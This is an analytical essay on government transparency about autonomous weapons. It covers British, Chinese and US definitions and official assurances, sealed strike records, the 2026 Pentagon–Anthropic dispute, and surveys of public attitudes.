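On December 1, 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution* after a year's inquiry into AI in weapons. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the committee wanted autonomous weapons to have democratic endorsement, which it thought would require better public understanding and a larger role for Parliament. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) complained that the committee's members came entirely from the political and security establishment, so they were not radical critics of the armed forces.

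In February 2024, the government replied to the committee's recommendations in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The committee had asked the government to give Parliament enough information to examine the policy, and warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". It acknowledged that some information was sensitive, but noted that Parliament already had ways of handling such information.

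The ministry agreed that accountability was paramount and pointed to the evidence and closed briefings it had given the committee. It promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", but did not say which committee would receive the information, how often, or who would decide what was suitable. US law, by contrast, specifies some of what the defence committees must receive.

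The committee also wanted the government to engage with the public about autonomous weapons. The ministry replied that defence officials do not widely consult or poll the public. It said it learned about different views through its ethics panel, public events, academics, campaigners and outside research, such as another department's survey of attitudes to data and AI. These sources may tell officials what interested people think, but they are a poor way to find out whether the wider public has misunderstood a ministerial statement.

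Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) records the Lords debate on the report, in which the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, gave the government's reply "two cheers". He welcomed several commitments, including a review of the ethics panel to make its advice more transparent. But he said the government had accepted the need for parliamentary accountability while seemingly making no effort to show how it would work.

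Remarks by another member of the committee, Lord Hamilton, illustrate the problem. He told the House that crews could use Phalanx manually or as a completely automated system, and that he would be surprised if the navy were not using the automatic mode against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Hamilton had once been responsible for some of the ministry's procurement and had just spent a year studying such weapons. His listeners still could not tell whether he did not know which mode the ships were using or was not free to say.

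#### Why the government refused a definition

The committee had proposed a definition close to the American one. Britain would call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. Weapons with some autonomy in these functions would be "partially" autonomous. The government declined to adopt any official definition "at this time". It worried that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, although it did not accuse the committee of wanting this.

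The proposed definitions focus on what a system could do, including its latent functions, regardless of the controls on it. The Ministry of Defence objected that even systems "prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice" could become targets for a ban because of their "underlying system potential".

Suppose Britain buys a drone that could choose its own targets, and engineers lock that function. If the ministry describes the function and the lock, it gives campaigners for a ban official evidence that the drone has the potential they object to. Saying only that an operator approves every strike would give them much less evidence. A full account of the safeguards therefore carries a diplomatic risk that a vague assurance avoids, which gives states a motive to say little about latent functions. That motive is not evidence that Britain has concealed one.

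The worry about a ban has some basis. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a treaty under which states would not develop or use weapons "capable of autonomous target selection and engagement". The treaty would still have allowed remotely controlled and some semi-autonomous weapons, under strict conditions. But Gubrud and Altmann observed that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one might take no more than a software switch. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon with such a switch was legal. If they allowed it only if the owner could demonstrate effective safeguards, states would have a reason to describe those safeguards.

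#### Developments since the reply

The ministry kept its promise to publish rules on AI, issuing JSP 936 later in 2024. In April 2024, Lisvane saw no sign of progress on the definition. His committee existed only for the 2023 inquiry, and UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page lists no current inquiries, so it is not pressing the government for an answer. The 2026 decisions on NATO's directive and on anti-drone technology show that the ministry still withholds much about targeting and air defence.

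### A disclosure plan for one gun

The British ministry came close to discussing a real case when it told the Lords that a fight at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. It could go further by sorting information about a particular gun according to who needs it and what an enemy would gain from it. The table does this for a ship's gun such as Phalanx.

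| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which operating modes the gun has | Public | Members of Parliament and makers already discuss them openly |
| Which post or rank may authorise automatic mode | Public | Shows who is responsible, and is of little use to an attacker |
| Whether a person can stop an attack, and at which stages | Public | Corrects the most likely misunderstanding without giving exact times |
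| What crews learn about false alarms, and how often they requalify | Public | Allows people to judge whether supervision is realistic |
| How often crews used automatic mode in a current operation | Cleared legislators, with totals made public later | A recent pattern could show when a ship is less well protected |
| Rules for using automatic mode in a current operation | Cleared legislators | Legislators can check them against public policy, but an enemy could exploit them |
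| Typical time available for a veto | Cleared legislators, with "seconds" or "minutes" made public | A precise figure could help an enemy plan an attack |
| Known failures, near misses and test results | Cleared legislators, with a general summary made public | An enemy could try to reproduce a failure |
| Thresholds for speed, distance and angle | Secret | An enemy could design a missile to evade them |
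| The mode a particular ship is using now | Secret | An attacker could time an attack accordingly |
| Source code and details of the radar signal | Secret | Could help an enemy deceive the gun, and may belong to the maker |

Some of these placements are debatable. A navy might object that publishing its training would expose any weakness in it. But the course outline and the interval between tests would reveal much less than crews' scores, which belong with the other test results. Patriot's history also suggests that secrecy about weak training can harm an army's own side. Crews had not learned that the software misclassified aircraft, and outsiders who might have pressed the Army to tell them did not know either.

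Failures are the hardest item to disclose, because the public has a strong interest in knowing that a gun sometimes mistakes a helicopter for a missile, but the exact conditions that cause the mistake could help an enemy. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a standard document for each military AI system, listing its known failure modes, appropriate uses and representative training data, to give the armed forces and Congress the same evidence about where the system is likely to fail. A ministry could publish a shorter version that names the type of mistake and describes how crews guard against it.

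"Secret" in the table means secret from the public and most legislators. A judge or an accident investigator might still need to know the thresholds, as investigators did when they examined why Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile.

Under closed oversight, as with the classified reports to Congress, legislators may be unable to correct a misleading public statement. The First-tier Tribunal dealt with a similar problem in Gibbons's case. He gave the judges 15 questions or topics to raise with the ministry's witness in closed session, and then received a summary, or "gist", of the answers. A parliamentary committee could likewise take questions from the public, put them to officials in private, and publish as much of the answers as security allowed. Even one sentence from the committee confirming that the ministry's public account of the gun was accurate would be worth more than the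 ministry's own assurance, provided the committee was free to withhold that confirmation.

An example from Lord Hamilton's speech shows how little a bare denial achieves. While he was on the committee, newspapers reported that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulation. The committee asked the United States, which said it had never happened. Hamilton told the House, "That might be true—who knows?"

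### Sealed records

An army could also let outsiders check its account of an attack later, without publishing anything useful to an enemy at the time. Gubrud and Altmann's proposal relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same one.

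Suppose an operator on the ground orders an armed drone to fire a missile at 14:03:20, and the missile leaves the drone two seconds later. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the following would happen:

1. The operator's console saves the video and data that the operator saw, the commands it received, and a film of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps from physical keys that each of them must guard.
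2. A "glass box" calculates a hash of the part of the record covering the moments up to and including the command, and adds the time. The name reflects the fact that its hardware and software are open to inspection, unlike those of a black box.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records the launch at 14:03:22. The two times show that the command came before the shot.
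4. The armed forces keep the full record. International inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times, and check that the boxes are working.
5. If someone later alleges that the drone attacked by itself, the state gives the record to an inquiry. Investigators calculate its hash again and compare it with the one the inspectors hold.

If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. If the state refuses to produce the record or the codes differ, the inquiry has good reason for suspicion. The scheme was designed for a treaty, but a country could adopt a simpler version alone by publishing each hash or depositing it with an independent auditor. The logs in Senator Kelly's bill would be suitable for this. After an accident like the loss of the Tornado, investigators could use an unaltered record to establish which operating mode the battery was in.

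Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch, and parts of it need more work. They wrote that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". But the database would also contain the times, which, if unencrypted, could reveal when and how often a country's weapons had fired. They also wanted states to be able to reveal only selected details to an inquiry. If each record had only one hash, investigators would need the whole record to check any of it. Engineers could instead hash each part of the record separately, so that a state could disclose the operator's commands but not the drone's sensor data.

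Inspectors could retrieve the second glass box from a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but not from a loitering munition like the Switchblade, which destroys itself along with anything it carries. The box on the operator's console would survive and could show that a person approved the strike, but not what the munition did after losing its link, which may be the fact in dispute.

The scheme also has limits that better engineering might not remove. A matching hash proves that the record has not changed since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true. Someone could feed the console false video, or program a device to press the approval button. An unregistered weapon would leave no record. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, since an operator could lend a colleague their key.

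Sealed records also cannot rule out a latent autonomous function. Even if they show that a person approved every past attack, the drone might still be able to make the next one by itself. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the necessary inspection far too intrusive. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they therefore proposed combining the records with routine inspections of places where states develop, test and keep such weapons. They expected that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That expectation seems more plausible for a large armed aircraft than for a software update to a small drone.

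Records would be only indirect evidence of an operator's judgment. They might show that an alert appeared four seconds before the deadline and that the operator approved the attack after one second. If the same operator approved every alert that quickly, investigators would have reason to suspect that the approvals were reflexive. But they would still need to ask what the operator already knew about the target, because someone who had been watching it for ten minutes might reasonably decide in a second.

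## How official definitions and assurances are worded and misread

Few people read targeting manuals or inspect sealed records of attacks, so most of what the public hears about these weapons is a sentence or two from a minister or spokesperson, repeated in a news story. Even an accurate statement can leave people with a false belief, often because officials mean something different by "autonomous" or "in the loop" than their listeners do.

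### Britain's high threshold

For years the British Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" only for very advanced machines. According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, in 2011 it described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions might not be predictable. A 2017 doctrine publication, which the ministry later withdrew, similarly defined fully autonomous weapons as "machines with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide what to do without depending on human oversight and control.

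To meet the British definition of autonomous, a machine ordered to keep a supply road open would have to work out for itself that this means watching the bridges, telling smugglers from soldiers and perhaps attacking nobody. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, is autonomous under the American definition because it selects and attacks a radar without further help from an operator. It does not meet the British definition because it does not understand why its operators want the radar destroyed.

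*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* judged that the 2011 wording seems to require self-awareness close to general artificial intelligence, and called the American definition more realistic, though nonspecific. Watts agreed with critics that the British threshold was very high and "possibly unattainable". He also agreed that it differed from many other countries' definitions, which made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate.

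The threshold has some merit, because a machine that interprets orders would raise problems that a gun following fixed rules does not. The ministry could mark the difference by calling Phalanx "automated". But the narrow definition of "autonomous" becomes a problem when officials use it in a denial. In November 2022 the ministry stated in its doctrine on air power that Britain "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems, and has no intention of developing them", and almost every term in that statement leaves something out.

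| Words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "does not possess" | What Britain may own later |
| "autonomous" | Under the 2017 definition, any weapon that attacks by itself but cannot interpret a commander's intent |
| "aircraft systems" | Guns, ships and ground vehicles, and perhaps loitering munitions, if the ministry counts them as munitions |
| "no intention" | A change of plan, since an intention is not a promise |
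| "developing" | Buying from abroad, as Britain did with the Switchblade |

Under the 2017 definition, Britain could have bought Harpies and the statement would still have been true. Nothing suggests that it did buy them, and the statement may well have been true in the American sense too. But readers could not tell which sense the ministry meant, and the government's refusal in 2024 to adopt an official definition did not make this clearer.

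Someone who read the sentence quickly could easily conclude that no British weapon can attack without a person's approval, which is wrong because Phalanx can. But Watts named nobody who had made this mistake, and critics of the British definition had noticed how narrow it was, so they were not misled.

Watts also quotes a newer assurance that the British government opposes weapons that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A government could count designing a Harpy, testing it, and choosing where and when to launch it as human involvement, but many listeners will picture a person approving each attack. Watts also objects that the 2022 policy paper discusses concerns about "introducing" autonomy to the use of weapons. The word makes autonomy sound like something still to come, though British ships have carried Phalanx for decades.

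### China's five conditions

China has set an even higher threshold. Its April 2018 position paper for the GGE listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon must be lethal and must work without human intervention or control during the entire task. It must be impossible to stop once started, and it must kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It must also learn from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

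Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, since it would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. A manufacturer could keep a weapon outside the definition by adding an off switch. The table applies the Chinese, British and American wording to four cases. Apart from the descriptions of Phalanx, the classifications are inferences from the texts, not official rulings.

| Weapon | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
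|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous, because it cannot interpret intent | Not covered, because it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, with a supervisor | "Automated" | Not covered, because the crew can stop it |
| Switchblade, as its maker describes it | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered, because an operator approves the strike |
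| Imaginary machine that decides for itself how to keep a road open, but obeys an order to stop | Autonomous, if it attacks without further approval | Autonomous | Not covered, because someone can stop it |

In the same month, China told the GGE that it wanted a short agreement banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. People who heard only this could think that China had offered to give up drones that choose their own targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, listed China among the countries calling for a ban, with a note that China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons and not their development or production. The note was a useful correction, but China's definition limits the offer much more, because even a complete ban on the weapons it covers would leave the Harpy legal.

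In 2022 China clarified its position somewhat by separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have much the same five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control. This acknowledged that a weapon can be autonomous without having all five characteristics, but which weapons count as acceptable now depends largely on what China means by control.

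### Two mistakes about American policy

The American definition has a low threshold, so American officials cannot truthfully deny having autonomous weapons the way British officials could. The usual mistakes about the United States concern its rules. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

The directive sets out when a weapon needs extra review before anyone develops it, but neither prohibits nor permits any specific type. Lawfare describes a "widespread misperception", inside and outside the Pentagon, that it bans certain kinds of weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that people had misunderstood the original 2012 version in opposite ways. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside the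 building thought autonomous weapons were forbidden.

These are insiders' impressions rather than survey results, but they are better evidence of misreading than anything Watts found in Britain. They also suggest that access to information is not enough to prevent misreading, since Pentagon staff could read the directive whenever they liked and some would have needed it for their work.

The wording probably explains part of the confusion. A reader who takes "human judgment" to mean a person looking at a target and deciding will think the directive requires someone to approve each target, but the Pentagon also counts a commander's earlier decision about where and when to switch on an automatic gun. A new autonomous weapon needs the consent of several very senior officials, so a junior engineer might reasonably suppose that they never give it.

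The Pentagon tried to correct these mistakes when it revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible, said that one aim was "to ensure a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). In announcing the revision, the Department of Defense presented itself as "a transparent global leader". Although the revised text was clearer, the Congressional Research Service still found the supposed ban in news reports three years later.

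Other official language added to the problem. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that in 2021 the deputy secretary of defense applied the department's ethical principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy defined.

An accurate statement about procedure can suggest something false about weapons. A spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Phalanx and Patriot were in service, and American diplomats had called them autonomous in 2018, but readers could easily have taken the statement to mean that the United States had no autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense thought that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived the requirement.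 Officials could also have classed a weapon as semi-autonomous because of its intended use.

Specialists sometimes read more into the directive than it contains. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the standard of appropriate judgment means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. But the Pentagon treats weapons that a supervisor can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, and it allows others. The Senate committee's 2026 proposal to require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon would also have added little if the directive already guaranteed this.

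The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) stayed closer to the directive's wording in a letter to the defense secretary, writing that its procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination". That is right in one sense, but a drone could meet the Pentagon's rule by stopping its attack without a human command. Voters would be mistaken if they took the senator to mean that a person can always call the drone back.

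### The Army's ATLAS notice

In February 2019 the US Army tried within days to correct a misunderstanding of its notice inviting companies to contribute to ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The system was meant to help the crews of armoured vehicles, and the Army wanted technology that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the existing manual process. The news site Quartz had reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into "AI-powered killing machines".

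The verb "engage" encouraged this reading. In military English, to engage a target is to attack it, and the notice did not make clear that a soldier would still do the attacking. The programme's full name did not reassure anyone either. If the engineers' later account was correct, the journalists had misunderstood the project, but they had not obviously misread the notice.

The Army then added a paragraph to the notice stating that all autonomous functions in weapons remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change policy. This was accurate, and it addressed the fear that the Army had abandoned the rules, but it did not explain what an ATLAS crew would do. The directive is also widely misunderstood, and readers who mistakenly believed that it banned autonomous weapons would have concluded that ATLAS could not be one, which does not follow.

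Army engineers gave a more useful explanation in interviews soon afterwards. The software would point out possible targets, and a soldier would decide whether they were hostile and have to press a physical switch before the gun could fire. This explanation described the crew's work, as Watts later asked Britain to do, and also a limit on the system's capability, since the software could not operate the switch. If the Army had put it in the original notice, Quartz would have had a much weaker story. Nobody seems to have asked people who had already read the headline whether the explanation changed their minds.

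### American statements in 2026

#### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the terms on which the armed forces could use Anthropic's Claude AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had clashed with the company over autonomous warfare, according to OffSeq's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The Lieber Institute says the Pentagon resisted extra limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

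Those words would let the Pentagon use Claude in an autonomous weapon if the law allowed it and the weapon passed its reviews, but they do not show that it planned to. A customer can refuse a restriction because it wants to do the forbidden thing, or because it does not want a supplier deciding such questions. People who took the refusal as proof of a plan went beyond the evidence, as did anyone who thought Pentagon rules proved there could be no such plan.

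The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the company's most important safety principles. Responsibility is a weaker condition than approval, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody supervises. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* noted that, without the full contract, outsiders could hardly tell what people would be "in the loop" for. It also cited a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm whether a person had reviewed an AI system's decision before a strike.

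The argument was confusing partly because "fully autonomous weapons" sounded like a future invention. Transformer explained that the companies do not oppose such weapons in principle but think the technology is not ready. By the Pentagon's definition, however, the United States has had autonomous weapons since long before Anthropic was founded. Just Security observed that nobody agrees on what the term means.

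#### "Always been in the loop"

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official in June 2026, after President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive. The official cited the directive as assurance that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News included the same sentence, so it was probably a prepared answer.

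The statement that a person is always "in the loop" is false if the phrase has its usual meaning, that the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used an automatic mode that left them "on the loop", able to stop an attack but not required to approve it. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it sets rules for weapons that can attack without a person's approval.

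The official may have meant something looser, for example that a person always decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. The next sentence of the statement supports this reading, since it places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command rather than the software. But in that sense the crew that launches a Harpy is also in the loop, so the assurance no longer distinguishes a weapon that needs approval from one that does not.

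The official also told NOTUS that Pentagon policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The assurance covers only critical decisions, and the official did not explain which decisions the department considers critical.

Two years earlier, Craig Martell, the department's own head of AI, had been more candid. He asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore," according to The Washington Times (2024). At the same event, a colonel described a move from decisions that people drive to actions that people supervise. Martell and the 2026 official probably cannot both be right if they meant the same thing by "in the loop".

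American diplomats were also more careful than the official. In Geneva in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports. The United States could, without contradicting itself, say that its operators are always in the loop and refuse to make this a legal duty. But someone who heard only the assurance would be surprised by the refusal.

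The assurance does not seem to have misled the journalists who received it. NOTUS paraphrased it as a claim that people would remain "integral" to deploying automated weapons, which is vaguer and more defensible than what the official said. CNN also noted that the directive leaves "appropriate" judgment open to interpretation. Readers who remember only the quotation may have a different impression.

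#### The presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the revision of the directive. It requires military AI to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under this definition, an army could correct the software after an attack had gone wrong, but an ordinary reader might think "controllable" means that a person controls each attack.

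The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not for the choice of targets. CSIS nevertheless cited this accountability in arguing that the Pentagon should extend its definition of autonomous weapons to targeting software. CSIS may still have understood the memorandum's general aim correctly, because the White House stresses the chain of command elsewhere in the text.

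Critics could also read too much into the memorandum. The order to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" does not mention human approval, and the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to weaken it. In his letter, Gallego mostly asked what the revision would do. He went further when talking to NOTUS, warning of what happens "once you allow AI to take humans out" of decisions to kill. People could take this to mean that current policy forbids removing humans from those decisions, which is an old misreading of the directive.

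#### The war with Iran

The public heard the assurance about operators in the loop during an argument about a different kind of technology, AI models that analyse data and help identify likely targets. American forces used such models in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. NOTUS wrote that Claude had reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. American forces also struck a girls' school that was listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data.

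When CNN asked for the latest legal guidance on using AI in war, the official cited a directive on weapons. Software that only recommends targets doesn't fire anything, and an aircrew could attack a recommended building with an ordinary bomb that nobody would call autonomous. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right if it can select and engage targets without an operator, which would bring more of this technology under the directive. For software that only advises, "a human is in the loop" is almost true by definition, so the public learns very little from it.

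The more important question is how carefully people checked the recommendations. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and may have planned some strikes weeks before. According to the Lieber Institute, Israeli operators in the war in Gaza often spent only about twenty seconds on each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender. An Israeli spokesperson could still have said truthfully that a person approved every strike. The rules for Lavender differed markedly from American doctrine.

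In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that rely on AI, Oliverio reported. They did not accuse the Pentagon of lying about the approvals. As the school strike shows, an officer who relies on an old database can approve an attack in good faith and still hit the wrong building. The reports of outdated data do not establish that AI chose the school, and readers who assume it did may be overestimating AI's role.

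#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quoted him at length on buying, adapting and organising, but included nothing from him on who would approve attacks. He spoke of "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters", meaning human specialists.

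The command's official mission also suggests that "autonomous" often just means "without a crew on board". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) published details in December of a memo that gives the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned drone may still need several people. CSIS estimates that three to six people work on a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single video-guided drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack.

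A newspaper reader who saw only the name could reasonably think that the United States had created a command for weapons that choose their own targets. The command may eventually have some, and neither its name nor its mission rules them out. The British doctrine statement could make weapons sound less autonomous than they are, and this name could make them sound more autonomous, because officials chose the same adjective for both.

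Specialists also use "autonomous" inconsistently. In the paper with the estimate of three to six people, CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest. A few pages later, it warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

### The case for short assurances

Governments can fairly reply that they cannot define their terms in every answer. A spokesperson has a few seconds on television or two lines in a news story, and most people want to know whether soldiers are still in charge. If a ministry's drones all attack only on an operator's command, "an operator approves every strike" is accurate and answers the question. Explaining a function that crews never use might alarm people about something that is not happening.

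Officials can reply that critics confuse existing weapons with imagined ones. If campaigners call Phalanx a killer robot, the public may picture a machine that hunts people through a city rather than a gun that shoots at missiles. American diplomats have told the GGE that armed forces have used autonomous functions for decades. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, made a similar point to Task & Purpose, citing the land mine, which cannot distinguish friend from foe and is hard to recall. In the same article, a retired general, Ross Coffman, said that the United States was not using AI to replace people, although he thought China, Russia, North Korea and Iran wanted to.

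The American standard's flexibility also has a practical defence, because detailed promises go out of date. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology might be obsolete within six months. Horowitz said he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 directive to cope with new technology. He was not very worried about the revision, he said, because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons.

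Much of this is persuasive. Some critics do exaggerate, and the story about the Kargu-2 in Libya spread further than the evidence justified. But officials are also imprecise about autonomy. The British ministry wrote of "introducing" autonomy that its ships already had, and the American official's "always" covered decades in which Patriot and Phalanx crews could let the machine fire by itself. The need for flexible rules also doesn't justify describing them vaguely. The Pentagon could keep its standard of appropriate judgment and still explain what it considers appropriate for C-RAM.

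An assurance can be both short and clear. A minister could say, "This drone can choose targets by itself. Our crews keep that function switched off, and an operator approves every strike." This separates what the drone can do from how crews use it. It would be harder to say if the ministry wanted to hide the drone's abilities from an enemy, and it might frighten some listeners, who would learn about the function and the safeguard at the same time. Leaving out the first sentence would avoid frightening them, but they could still learn about the function from the manufacturer's brochure.

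## What surveys show about public views of autonomous weapons

Pollsters have rarely asked what people already believe about autonomous weapons, although those beliefs partly determine whether an official's assurance misleads them. Most surveys measure approval, for example by asking whether people support weapons that choose their own targets. To measure knowledge, pollsters would ask factual questions, such as whether any weapon in American service can attack without an operator's approval (Patriot can) or whether Pentagon policy bans autonomous weapons (it doesn't).

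Whether people approve of autonomous weapons is a poor guide to what they know about them. Two people may both oppose the weapons even though one thinks armies already use them everywhere and the other thinks they exist only in films. None of the surveys described below asked a factual question such as how widely armies use these weapons. The closest were a small American survey in which people estimated how often drones would misidentify targets, and a four-country survey in which many people said they did not know enough to answer.

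### Nine countries in 2026

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey between January 28 and March 2, with quotas for age, gender and region. Because the survey was online, the results describe people who use the internet. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three involved lethal force and three did not. The researchers intended the uses within each set to involve people progressively less.

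| Use of AI | Germany | France | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Not lethal: recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Not lethal: controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Lethal: identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
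| Lethal: suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Lethal: destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people leaned towards accepting almost every use on the list. The last use on the list had the lowest average in all nine countries, but only in Britain was that average below the midpoint. Acceptance fell more when the person was removed than when AI moved closer to the attack. In Germany, for example, the average fell by 0.12 between identifying targets and suggesting attacks, then by another 0.65 when the system attacked by itself.

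The six uses differ in more than lethality and automation, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of either. The researchers treat suggesting attack options as an example of a lethal use with a human in the loop, but the question does not mention an operator. None of the six descriptions includes a weapon that fires only after a person approves, or one that could attack on its own but whose crew never lets it. The survey therefore shows little about how people would judge a latent autonomous function.

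#### What went with support

General attitudes to AI predicted people's answers best. The researchers averaged each respondent's six ratings and compared the result with the respondent's other views. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher on a seven-point scale rated its military uses 0.45 points higher. People who scored one point higher on hawkishness, meaning willingness to accept military force, rated those uses 0.17 points higher.

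Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with the average of the six ratings (−0.01), but most of the six uses do not involve such decisions. When Jungherr and colleagues looked only at the system that attacks by itself, in an analysis they had not planned, moral opposition did predict lower ratings, with a standardised effect of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits.

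People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10 points), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, or they may regard AI as powerful enough to do both good and harm. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations or show that liking AI causes people to accept its military use.

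Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. Respondents in China and Taiwan were more favourable than Europeans. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive than those who didn't.

### American polls of 2025 and 2026

Americans are much less divided when pollsters ask about a principle. On February 25, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for a technology think tank, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79 per cent said that a person should always make the final decision on using lethal force, including 81 per cent of Democrats and 81 per cent of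 Republicans. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reported a similar figure from an advocacy group's poll, in which 75 per cent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force, rather than leaving them entirely to AI.

These results do not show whether people know the current rules. The poll counts all respondents who want a human to make every final decision together, though some may mistakenly believe that Pentagon policy already requires this and others may know that it does not and want to change it.

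Morning Consult also found that 75 per cent of respondents thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. This is closer to a factual belief, but people's answers still depend on which weapon they have in mind and how many mistakes they would tolerate.

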